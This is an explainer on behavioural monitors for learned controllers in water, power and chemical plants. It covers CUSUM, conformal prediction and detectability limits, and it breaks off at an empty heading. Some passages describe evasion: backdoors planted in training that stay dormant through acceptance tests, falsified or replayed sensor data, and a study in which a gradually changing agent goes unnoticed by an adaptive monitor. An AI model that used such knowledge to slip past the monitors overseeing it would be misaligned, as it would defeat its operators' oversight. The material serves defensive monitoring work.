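# Behavioural monitoring of learned controllers in infrastructure: what the evidence shows and how monitors should be tested

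## Learned controllers and how a behavioural monitor watches them

A behavioural monitor is a program that watches another program control physical equipment. It compares the controller's inputs and actions over time with records of normal operation, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Interest in such monitors has grown because some controllers now follow rules that nobody wrote. Waterworks, power grids, cooling plants, traffic signals and chemical plants have long run on automatic control, but engineers chose the rules and could read them. A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error, usually in the form of a neural network, which is much harder to read. Google has used learned controllers for data-centre cooling, and the Japanese oil company ENEOS has used them for chemical production. How much protection a monitor adds depends on where the controller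 sits in the plant and what kind of problem the monitor has to detect.

### The control loop and its layers

Automatic control works in a loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the measurement to the controller. The controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the physical process, the sensor measures the change, and the loop repeats. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on industrial systems, describes loops that repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and nested loops in which one loop supplies the set point for another.

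Nesting gives an industrial system its layers. At the bottom, local controllers each look after one process or machine. Most of them use a formula known as PID, which works out a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. Supervisory control sits above them. It gathers readings from a whole site, or from sites many kilometres apart, and sends set points down. In one layout in the NIST guide the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. Operators work at this level too, and alarms appear on their screens. (The US cybersecurity agency builds on a similar layered model in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).)

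An interlock forces the plant into a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit, whatever the controller commands. Larger interlocks have their own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. Designers traditionally kept interlocks physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a failure there could not disable them, though NIST notes that some newer products let the two systems communicate.

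A learned controller can attach to this structure at several points. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, reviewed the heating and cooling of buildings and found four:

- It can tune an existing PID loop, for which it needs only permission to change that loop's settings.
- It can replace the PID controller and drive the valve itself. That takes full authority over the actuator, and the review calls for a layer of constraints between the two.
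- It can work together with model predictive control, a method that plans ahead using a model of the building. This needs a calibrated model and forecasts of weather and prices.
- It can choose set points and leave the PID loops to reach them.

Chemical plants show a similar split. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) found learned control both in the loops that hold a variable steady and in the layer above, which adjusts set points to suit prices and demand.

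Where a learned controller attaches to the control system determines what counts as an action for the monitor. A controller that writes set points may act once for every hundred cycles of the loops beneath it, and each command can look like one an operator might have entered. Any harm it does happens slowly, through local loops that are all working correctly.

### Policies and trajectories

A controller's policy is the rule that assigns a command to each situation, unlike a fixed list of commands carried out in order. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trying commands, receiving a reward or penalty after each one, and adjusting the policy to improve the total. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a toy reactor described by its temperature and the concentration of a chemical. When the reactor is at medium temperature, the command "high coolant" cools it with 90% probability,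 and with 10% probability a disturbance keeps it at medium temperature. The penalty grows with distance from the target and with energy use. The program is not told how to cool the reactor and has to learn this from the penalties.

A trajectory is the time-ordered record of such a run. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of standard tests for monitors, stores five things at each step: the observed state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the run has ended. Real plants often lack the reward. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that computing it during operation may take human supervision or costly extra instruments, so they advise designing monitors that do not need it.

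The probability of a trajectory is a product of alternating terms. Write x for the state, u for the command, π for the policy and p for the behaviour of the plant:

p(trajectory) = p(x₀) × π(u₀ | x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀, u₀) × π(u₁ | x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, u₁) × …

The π terms belong to the controller and the p terms to the plant. A trajectory can be strange because the controller issued an odd command or because the plant responded oddly to an ordinary one. An operator cannot tell which from a single score for the whole record. The formula also shows why errors build up, since each command helps determine the next state, which determines the next command.

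### The steps of a monitor

Building a monitor starts with collecting normal trajectories. Mittag and colleagues used thirty runs of up to 500 steps each, all with the same finished policy. That is enough for a simulator, but a working plant would need records that cover its seasons and maintenance days, or the monitor will flag the first cold week as a fault.

The engineers then fit a model of normal behaviour. The simplest model records the average of each reading and how the readings vary together, and the monitor measures how far each new set of readings is from that pattern. Another uses the mean, slope and range of readings over a recent window. A third predicts the next state from the current state and the command, and the monitor treats a large prediction error as a sign of trouble. Engineers can also write down physical relations that ought to hold, such as how much pressure a pump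 adds at a given flow.

Once it has this description, the monitor scores each new step, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence that something is wrong, and compares the score with a threshold. Most of the detectors in OOD-RL-Bench set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from normal runs, while one uses the highest score from normal data held back from fitting. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for planted behaviour, uses the 95th percentile, so about 5% of normal scores exceed the threshold by construction. If a monitor scored a plant every five minutes, that would be about 14 scores on an ordinary day. *BehaviorGuard* therefore intervenes only after an unbroken run of high scores.

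After an alarm, the monitor can call an operator or hand over to the fallback controller. The handover design is called Simplex. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces it to work by Seto and by Sha, which engineers later developed for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a Simplex system as having an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. Engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each system. The simpler controller usually performs worse, so switching too readily tends to reduce performance, and Müller and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms wear operators out.

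### Two other ways to watch a controller

An action check tests one command at a time against fixed limits or a short forecast, and blocks or corrects any that fail before the actuator moves. In that respect it protects better than a monitor, which usually can't react until some abnormal behaviour has occurred. The two can work together, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes both in its version of the Simplex loop. But an action check enforces only the rules that somebody thought to write, and it doesn't use data from the last few hours.

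A monitor can also read the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes. Müller and colleagues describe a detector that reads them from the second-to-last layer. Activations may show signs of trouble that commands do not, but reading them requires access to the network, which a manufacturer may refuse because the network is its product.

"Black-box" monitors often need data from inside the controller. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a monitor that reads the controller's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward each action will bring. BehaviorGuard needs the probability that the policy gave to every possible action. A plant that bought its controller from a vendor will have its sensor readings and the commands the controller sent, but it won't have the Q-values or the action probabilities unless the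 vendor exposes them.

### A tank that drains overnight

An invented town water tank has a floor of 200 square metres, so each metre of depth holds 200 cubic metres. The water is 4 metres deep at midnight, and the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour through the night. The inlet valve admits 2 cubic metres an hour for each percent of opening, so the level holds steady at 50%. The 400 cubic metres between the 2-metre and 4-metre marks are the reserve for the morning rush, which starts at six.

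A learned controller sets the valve every five minutes, and an action check tests each command. The valve must stay between 5% and 95% open, no command may move it by more than 5 percentage points, and the level forecast for ten minutes ahead must be above 1 metre. One night the controller closes the valve by 2 percentage points at every step for 100 minutes, then leaves it at 10%.

All 72 commands before six o'clock pass the check. The two-point changes are below the five-point limit, 10% is within the permitted range, and the level never falls faster than about 7 centimetres in ten minutes. By six the tank has lost 417 cubic metres, which has used up the reserve and left the level at 1.9 metres. This has not triggered the low-level interlock, which stops the pumps from running dry.

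Raising the check's floor from 1 metre to 2 would not help much. The town is supposed to use the reserve, and on an ordinary day the level falls below 2 metres by mid-morning, so the stricter check would intervene daily. On the bad night it would intervene at about a quarter to six, after the reserve had been used up. An engineer could set a separate floor for each hour of the night, but that would be a step towards describing normal behaviour over time.

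A monitor can do this with the level record alone. Suppose sixty normal nights show that the tank loses nothing on average and that small swings cancel out. The monitor keeps a running total, a method called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. At each step it adds the water lost since the last step and subtracts an allowance of 2 cubic metres:

total = max(0, previous total + loss − 2)

The total never passed 25 on the normal nights, so the engineers set the alarm at 30. On the bad night the loss grows by a third of a cubic metre per step. For six steps it stays within the allowance, so the total remains at zero. The total then climbs to 26 at step 18 and just over 30 at step 19, and the alarm sounds at 1:35. By then the tank has lost 63 cubic metres, and the operator has more than four hours before the reserve runs out.

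This example suits CUSUM, which is good at detecting a steady loss in one direction. In simulated tests by Mittag and colleagues, it ranked last of eight detectors on average. Because of the allowance, CUSUM would also miss a controller that lost slightly less than 2 cubic metres per step. The total would never rise above zero, but by six the controller would have drained about 140 cubic metres, a third of the reserve.

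### Why operators want one

Much of the tank monitor's appeal is that it used no information about the controller's network. It would work the same way on a controller from a vendor who discloses nothing, or after the vendor replaced the network, although engineers would then need new normal records. Sometimes even the ordinary signals are unavailable. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), on robots in ports, power plants and factories, notes that many sites lack the sensors or forbid low-level access for security reasons. Its monitor uses a camera instead, which adds noise at every stage, and the noise makes learned models much less accurate.

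Monitoring could also catch problems whose causes nobody listed, provided those causes change the signals that the monitor records. Müller and colleagues argue that a monitor should learn what normal behaviour looks like, because most abnormal examples are too rare or expensive to produce for anyone to collect a complete set. SMARLA instead trains on runs that its developers have labelled safe or unsafe, so it depends on having suitable failures in its training data.

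Finally, a monitor runs during operation. Testing before installation cannot cover every situation, and Zolfagharian and colleagues note that mathematically verifying a large learned policy quickly becomes computationally impractical.

### Four things to catch

People ask monitors to catch four quite different kinds of trouble. The same tank could drain for any of these reasons.

**Equipment faults and unfamiliar conditions.** The plant can change while the controller's policy stays the same. For example, a valve may stick at 10% while the controller keeps commanding 50%, or a heatwave may double demand and create a situation that the controller's training never covered (distribution shift). Some faults show at once, but others, such as slow wear, look almost normal at first, and a test for sudden outliers misses them. Unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, and operators will soon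 ignore a monitor that flags every hot day.

**With a badly specified objective**, the controller learns to drain the tank because training rewarded low pumping costs and left out the reserve. Nothing has broken. If the monitor's normal trajectories came from the same controller, its description of normal includes the draining. The monitor can catch the behaviour if the engineers took their records from an older, trusted controller, or if the behaviour appears only in new conditions. Müller and colleagues describe the second case, in which a controller keeps its skills in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong goal.

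An intruder can falsify sensor data by feeding the control system a false tank level. NIST's list of incidents a plant may face includes inaccurate information sent to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke operators into a harmful response. If the false record shows a steady 4 metres, the CUSUM monitor has no deviations to add up. *PIA* (2026) explains why learned detectors in water networks have this weakness: daily demand and pump switching cause most of the normal variation, and a replayed level trace fits within it. A physical relation that hardly varies is harder to fake. In the tank, the flow meters would show more water leaving than entering while the reported level stayed constant. This check works only if the flow meter readings are genuine. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* addresses the harder case in which an adversary corrupts the readings that the monitor itself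 needs.

Someone who tampers with a controller's training can plant a backdoor that makes it close a valve when a particular condition appears. Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker controlled the whole training process, and that the buyer has only the finished policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. Because the backdoor stays dormant the rest of the time, the controller may behave normally in the buyer's acceptance tests. The attacker can also choose when the valve closes, unlike the random failures caused by wear.

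A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a monitor that reliably detects stuck valves may still miss backdoors, which, unlike stuck valves, can be designed to look normal.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose engineers run the tank monitor on 1,000 normal nights and on 50 nights with simulated faults, and count the nights with at least one alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
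|---|---|---|---|
| Normal nights | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Faulty nights | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of faults that it flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Two thirds of the alarms are real, but only because faults make up nearly 5% of the test cases. If one night in 1,000 goes wrong in service, 1,000 nights will produce about 20 false alarms and an average of 0.8 real ones, so roughly one alarm in 26 will be real. If the false alarm rate were 2% per step rather than per night, the 72 steps between midnight and six would produce an average of more than one false alarm a night.

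Detection delay is the time between the start of the abnormal behaviour and the alarm. In the tank it was 95 minutes, and whether that is short enough depends on the reserve, which lasted nearly six hours. An average delay also depends on how missed cases are counted. Mittag and colleagues count a miss as an alarm on the last step of the run, so the same misses raise the average more when the run is longer.

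AUROC measures how well the scores separate abnormal from normal before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. If three abnormal nights score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal nights score 5, 4, 2 and 1, there are 12 pairs to compare. The 9 and the 6 are each higher than all four normal scores, and the 3 is higher than two of them, so the abnormal night scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

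A detector's AUROC can vary widely with the choice of normal cases. One detector in OOD-RL-Bench had an AUROC of 0.90 when its scores after a fault were compared with its scores before the fault. But its scores also tended to rise late in runs without faults, and its AUROC fell to 0.54 when the scores after a fault were compared with normal scores from the same points in a run.

A detector with a high AUROC can also raise its alarm very late. In the same tests, on a simulated moon lander, the detector with the best average AUROC (0.87) predicted each next state and scored the error. It took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on normal data. A detector that used summaries of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC (0.84) but took 49 steps.

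## Theory: what a monitor can guarantee and what it cannot detect

Because faults are rare, most of the tank monitor's alarms in service would be false. The ratio of false to real alarms is far higher for a monitor that scores every decision. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the monitor flags 1% of the normal ones, operators get about 1,050 false alarms, or nearly three a day. If the plant has one real fault that year and the monitor catches it, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

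The monitor's false alarm rate has to fall. Greater sensitivity would not help, because the monitor already catches the only fault. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about one normal decision in 105,000, and engineers would need years of normal records to confirm a rate that low. Statistical theory describes ways to reach such rates and limits on what any monitor can detect, but most of these results rest on assumptions that may not hold in a working plant.

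### Waiting for several flags in a row

Process plants often use a delay timer, which holds back an alarm until several readings in a row have crossed the threshold. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) calculates how much delay this adds, assuming that readings are independent and that all normal readings follow the same distribution.

On those assumptions, the rule rarely raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of normal steps and waits for five flags in a row before raising an alarm, as BehaviorGuard does. The chance that five given steps are all flagged is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, which works out to about one false alarm every thirty years.

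Requiring five flags in a row also delays real alarms, often by more than five steps. If a fault raises flags on 90% of steps, the alarm takes about 7 steps on average, or 35 minutes. If the fault raises flags on only half the steps, the average is 62 steps, or more than five hours, compared with about two steps for a single flag.

The assumption most likely to fail in a plant is that successive readings are independent. A tank's level depends heavily on its level five minutes earlier, and a heatwave raises demand for days. Feedback control adds to this dependence, because each command responds to earlier readings and affects later ones. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017) point out in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes* that feedback control creates strong correlations even in a process that had none without it.

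The thirty-year figure can be badly wrong if flags are correlated. Suppose the monitor still flags 5% of normal steps, but after one flag there is an 80% chance of another at the next step. The flags then come in about 1,050 bursts a year, and 41% of these last five steps or more, so operators get about 430 false alarms a year instead of 0.03. An engineer who measured only the share of flagged steps would find 5% in both cases, so the test has to count complete alarms over long, unbroken records.

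### The cumulative-sum test

A delay timer does not use the size of each reading, and one normal reading resets it. The CUSUM test from the tank example adds up the sizes, so a small shift that lasts can still raise an alarm. In its general form the test is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here xₜ is the latest reading's distance from the normal average, in standard deviations, k is the allowance and h is the alarm level.

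The formula comes from comparing how probable each reading is under a fault with how probable it is in normal operation. Suppose normal readings average 0 and a fault would raise the average to δ. For bell-shaped data, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is δ(x − δ/2), where x is the reading. This is why k should be δ/2, half the shift that engineers most want to catch. CUSUM adds up this evidence and restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture notes (Bourazas, 2026), cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no other test finds that shift faster for the same average time between false alarms.

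Engineers usually choose h from tables of average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The figures below come from the tables of SAS, a statistical software company, for k = 0.5 and a test that detects shifts in one direction. The times are based on one reading every five minutes.

| Alarm level h | Time to a false alarm | Delay, shift of 0.25 | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 |
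|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 readings (28 hours) | 77 (6.4 hours) | 27 (2.2 hours) | 8.4 (42 minutes) |
| 5 | 931 readings (3.2 days) | 142 (11.8 hours) | 38 (3.2 hours) | 10.4 (52 minutes) |
| 6 | 2,553 readings (8.9 days) | 251 (20.9 hours) | 51 (4.3 hours) | 12.4 (62 minutes) |

At h = 5, CUSUM takes less than an hour to detect a shift of one standard deviation, but nearly twelve hours to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. It is still much better than checking readings one at a time. CUSUM detects a shift of 0.5 standard deviations after 38 readings on average, while a rule that raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal takes 155.

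One false alarm every 3.2 days is still 113 a year, and watching for shifts in both directions doubles that. An approximation by Siegmund, which Bourazas also gives, shows what it would take to do better:

average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k², where b = h + 1.166

Replacing k with k − δ gives the delay after a shift of size δ. With k = 0.5, one false alarm a year requires h to be about 9.7. The delay is then about 20 readings, or 100 minutes, for a shift of 1, ten hours for a shift of 0.5, and six days for a shift of 0.25. The last delay is so long because a shift of 0.25 is smaller than the allowance, so the total still tends to fall and only a chance run of high readings triggers the alarm.

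Engineers can retune the test for small shifts. With k = 0.125 and the false-alarm rate kept at one a year, the delay for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations drops from six days to 19 hours, while the delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation rises to three hours. Moustakides's result implies that no test could detect the smaller shift in much less than 19 hours at that false-alarm rate if the readings are independent and normally distributed. If a shift that small could damage a plant sooner, the plant needs a better sensor or a larger safety margin.

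CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the problem started, which is when the total was last at zero before it began to climb. In the tank example, that estimate would have been 00:35, half an hour late, because the early losses were within the allowance. The test does not reliably show what changed, though. In one of Bourazas's examples, readings with the usual average but twice the usual standard deviation, which a noisy sensor could produce, set off the alarm after about 15 readings.

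As with delay timers, the assumption most likely to fail in a plant is that readings are independent. Bourazas gives the example of a test designed to average 200 readings between false alarms. The average falls to 38 when each reading's deviation includes half of the previous reading's deviation. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) did this with data from aluminium smelting, where readings at different times were correlated.

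This remedy restores the false alarm rate if the model is right, but it can make a lasting shift harder to detect. The model soon predicts new readings from the shifted ones, so its errors shrink. If each deviation carries over 90% of the last, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a lasting shift of only 0.23 standard deviations in the errors. The test with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then needs roughly 150 readings to detect the shift, instead of 10.

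### Forecasting whether a rule will be broken

CUSUM detects a change after it has started. A monitor can also forecast whether the plant is about to break a rule. Researchers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for how signals should behave over time. For the tank, the rule "the level stays above 2 metres from midnight to six" becomes

G[0,72] (level − 2 > 0)

where G means "always" and the numbers count five-minute steps. Another operator, F, means "at some point", so F[0,6] (valve > 50) requires the valve to open past 50% within half an hour.

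STL also gives each trajectory a margin, called its robustness. For an "always" rule, the margin is the smallest value the expression reaches, and for an "at some point" rule it is the largest. A positive margin means the plant kept the rule. On the bad night the level fell to 1.9 metres, so the margin was −0.1 metres.

A forecast of the margin may be wrong, and a technique called conformal prediction puts a limit on the error. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied it to STL rules. For the tank, their direct method would go as follows:

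1. The engineers train a forecasting model on some of the recorded nights and set aside K other nights for calibration.
2. They pick a time, say two o'clock, and have the model forecast the rest of each calibration night. They subtract the actual margin from the forecast margin, so a positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. They sort the K errors from lowest to highest and take the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This error is C, and δ is the failure rate they are willing to accept.
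4. At two o'clock on a new night, the monitor subtracts C from the forecast margin. It raises an alarm unless the result is positive.

With 99 calibration nights and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.3 metres. If the model forecasts a lowest level of 2.5 metres, the forecast margin is 0.5 metres and the corrected margin is 0.2 metres, so there is no alarm. A forecast of 2.2 metres gives a corrected margin of −0.1 metres, which triggers an alarm.

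The method guarantees that

P(actual margin ≥ forecast margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof assumes that the new night is like the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This argument works for any forecasting model, including a neural network. A poor model produces a large C and many needless alarms, but the guarantee still holds because it does not limit false alarms.

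"Like the other 99" means exchangeable with them. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2026) define exchangeable calibration and test samples as ones that have the same distribution and whose order does not matter. The method ranks whole nights, so readings within a night can be correlated to any degree, which is an advantage over the delay timer and CUSUM. But in a real plant the order of the nights matters, because seasons change, pumps wear, and engineers update the controller. The calibration nights all come from the past, so exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail.

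Even when the guarantee holds, it may offer little protection against rare failures, because the 5% applies to all nights and most nights are normal. If one night in 1,000 goes wrong, a monitor could miss every bad night and still be right on 99.9% of nights. To be sure of missing no more than a tenth of the bad nights, engineers would have to set δ at 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration nights, or about 27 years of records.

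The guarantee also covers only one forecast a night. A monitor that makes a new forecast at each of the 72 steps has 72 chances to be wrong. The simplest correction divides δ by 72, which raises the minimum number of calibration nights for a 5% failure rate from 19 to 1,439.

A model can forecast well on average but badly on one type of night. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, address this by sorting trajectories into modes, such as a vehicle turning left or going straight on, and calibrating each mode separately. In a plant, the modes might be ordinary running, start-up and maintenance. But each mode then needs its own calibration records, and a plant with two maintenance nights a year would need nearly ten years to collect 19 records for that mode.

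Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, apply a similar idea to individual steps of a learned controller. They count a step as unfamiliar if the probability of moving from one state to the next, given the action, differs from what it was in training. They describe their detector as guaranteeing detection at a chosen confidence level. Calibration on normal steps can control how often the detector raises false alarms, but how often it catches unfamiliar steps also depends on how much their scores differ from those of normal steps, which cannot be determined from normal data alone.

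### Allowing for a bounded shift

A robust version of conformal prediction allows the plant to differ from its calibration records by a limited amount. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that engineers know an upper limit, ε, on this difference. One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

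With this measure, the correction is to use an error near the 1 − δ + ε point of the ranking instead of one near 1 − δ. For δ = 5% and ε = 4%, that is the 99th percentile instead of the 95th, and the minimum number of calibration nights rises from 19 to 99. Once ε reaches δ, the method cannot give a finite bound.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. The random noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. They aimed for a bound that held on 80% of flights, and ran the experiment 50 times with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights per repetition. The ordinary direct method fell short of 80%. The robust version reached 80% with ε set at 0.142, which meant using roughly the 94th percentile of the errors. A second method, which bounds the forecast of each future state, reached the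 target even without the correction because its bounds were already more conservative.

Half a foot of extra noise is a small change, yet with ε at 0.142 the monitor could not have guaranteed a failure rate of 5% or even 10%. The researchers also had samples from both the original and the shifted conditions. In a companion study of a robot arm, they estimated the shift from 800 trajectories of each. A plant about to switch on a new controller has no records of the new conditions, so its engineers would have to guess ε. A known limit on the shift is therefore the assumption most likely to fail here.

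### Changes that leave no trace

A monitor cannot detect a change that does not alter its data. Suppose two identical tanks share one instrument, which reports their combined volume. A valve between them starts to leak, and 10 cubic metres an hour pass from tank A to tank B. The total stays the same while tank A runs dry. No threshold or algorithm could detect the leak, because the record is the same as it would be if the valve were sound.

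Control theory gives a general test for this. Write x for the plant's state, u for the commands, y for the measurements and f for the fault:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + E f(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B and E describe how commands and faults change it, and C describes what the instruments measure. The fault adds the following to the measurements:

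C E f(t−1) + C A E f(t−2) + C A² E f(t−3) + …

If this sum is zero at every step, the fault is undetectable from u and y. In the two tanks, E takes water from one and adds it to the other, and C adds the two volumes together, so every term is zero. A level gauge on either tank would make the sum nonzero. Engineers can run this calculation on a model of the plant before they build a monitor, and use it to decide where to put sensors. Recording commands also matters, because if the controller had opened the valve, the command would be in the trajectory even though the total volume never changed.

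An intruder can create the same situation by changing sensor readings to cancel the physical effects of an attack. To cancel them perfectly, the intruder needs an exact model of the plant and control of every sensor that the attack affects.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the plant follows the linear equations exactly, and its failure can make detection easier. Real tanks differ in shape, and the power a pump draws varies with the levels it works against. These effects may leave a small trace where the equations predict none. Whether a monitor can distinguish that trace from normal variation is a statistical question.

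### Changes that look almost normal

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions. Let P be the distribution of records from a normal plant and Q the distribution after a change. The divergence D(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over records from the changed plant. It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they become more different.

It limits every possible monitor. A mathematical result called the data-processing inequality, which Zhao and colleagues use for their robust method, implies that no calculation on a record can separate P and Q by more than the records themselves do. An alarm is the result of such a calculation. If a monitor flags a share α of normal records and a share β of changed ones, then

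β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)) ≤ D(Q‖P)

A simpler but looser version is β ≤ α + √(D/2). If D is 0.02 and the monitor flags 1% of normal nights, the full formula limits detection to 3.6% of changed nights. Only different or better measurements can raise that limit, not more training data or a larger neural network.

Suppose the tank's normal loss in each five-minute step varies independently, with a standard deviation of 4 cubic metres. A steady extra loss totalling 6.8 cubic metres by six o'clock then has a divergence of 0.02, so it is practically undetectable, and it is less than 2% of the reserve.

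The earlier CUSUM monitor missed a drain of almost 2 cubic metres per step. That drain has a divergence of about 9, which is easily large enough for the limit to allow detection. A test that added up the whole night's losses would catch it on 97% of nights while flagging 1% of normal ones. The earlier monitor therefore missed the drain because of the choice of test, which engineers could have fixed.

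With independent readings, divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a shift too small to find in an hour may be easy to find in a week. CUSUM, for example, finds a shift of half a standard deviation in 38 readings on average. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that predicts each sensor reading and scores the divergence between recent and normal prediction errors. They attribute its missed detections in one water dataset partly to three attacks that stayed within one standard deviation of normal noise, which they say limits any detector trained without labelled attacks. But the size of an attack limits detection only in combination with its duration and how the monitor adds up the evidence.

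To apply the bound, engineers need to know P, and they are likely to get it wrong by treating readings as independent. If 90% of each deviation in the tank's losses carried over to the next step, total losses would vary more between normal nights than if the losses were independent, and about four times as much water could go missing at the same divergence. P also changes with the seasons and wear, so records pooled over a year overstate the normal variation on any one night.

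### When the baseline keeps moving

A monitor can adapt to a changing plant by re-estimating normal behaviour from recent data. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that this creates a new weakness. They used control charts, which raise an alarm when a reading is too many standard deviations from a reference average. Their experiments were on a simulated group of language-model agents that exchanged information, not on a plant.

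With a fixed reference, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned and their normal behaviour changed. Updating the reference with recent data stopped most of those alarms. The chart still detected an agent that turned harmful abruptly, but it largely missed one that changed gradually, because the harmful behaviour became part of the reference.

Helm and colleagues also proved that a moving chart has only a limited time to detect a lasting shift, because once the shift fills the whole reference period, the chart raises alarms no more often than on normal data. CUSUM has the same problem if its reference moves. This matters in a plant even without an adversary. If a pump loses a little capacity each month and the monitor uses the last sixty nights as its reference, each night looks much like the ones before it, and the monitor may miss the decline.

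The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and share one distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. The assumption would not hold in a plant either, so the exact alarm rates would change. The basic problem would probably remain, because any average of recent data shifts to match a lasting change.

They also conjecture, without proving it, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every adversary. But plant engineers have information that the charts lacked. Engineers know when someone replaced a pump, and they can give the monitor the outdoor temperature so it doesn't have to relearn normal behaviour every summer. They can also keep the original reference and require a person to approve each update, but this brings back some of the false alarms of a fixed reference, and the person has to judge whether each change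 is legitimate.

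## Simulation experiments on faults and unfamiliar conditions

How soon a monitor detects a fault depends on how far the fault shifts the signals the monitor records. Theory cannot predict the size of that shift, so researchers usually measure it in a simulator, where they can start a fault at a known moment and repeat the run as often as they like. Most of the simulated systems are small standard problems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, a robot arm or a moon lander. The two infrastructure experiments described below simulated power grids, but neither tested a behavioural monitor.

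### Learning from past accidents

Zolfagharian and colleagues designed SMARLA to predict accidents. It reads the controller's Q-values, one for each available action, and sorts them into buckets of equal width. With a width of 0.2, Q-values of 7.31 and 7.38 fall into the same bucket. SMARLA treats two situations as the same if, for each action, their Q-values fall into the same bucket. This reduced 424,962 recorded situations in the cart-and-pole simulator to 1,659.

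At each step, SMARLA lists which of these situations the run has visited so far. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, turns the list into a probability that the run will end in an accident. SMARLA also calculates a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' predictions, and raises an alarm when the upper end passes 50%. The researchers tested it on 1,000 runs in each of three simulators.

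| Simulator | What counts as an accident | Accidents predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Cart strays too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 104 steps |
| Car in a valley | Car crosses the left-hand edge | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 74 steps |
| Motorway driving | Collision | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 3 steps |

In the driving simulator, more than half the alarms were false, even though 6% of the runs ended in a crash. Recording how often a run had visited each situation, instead of only whether it had, made predictions more accurate late in a run but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

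The training runs included between 215 and 279 accidents for each simulator, and the test runs came from the same controllers and simulators. SMARLA therefore learned to recognise familiar routes to an accident, and the experiment did not test it in unfamiliar conditions. When a run reached a situation that was missing from the training data, SMARLA ignored it and used only the situations that were in the data. A monitor for distribution shift would need to respond to the missing situations.

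### Disturbances that persist

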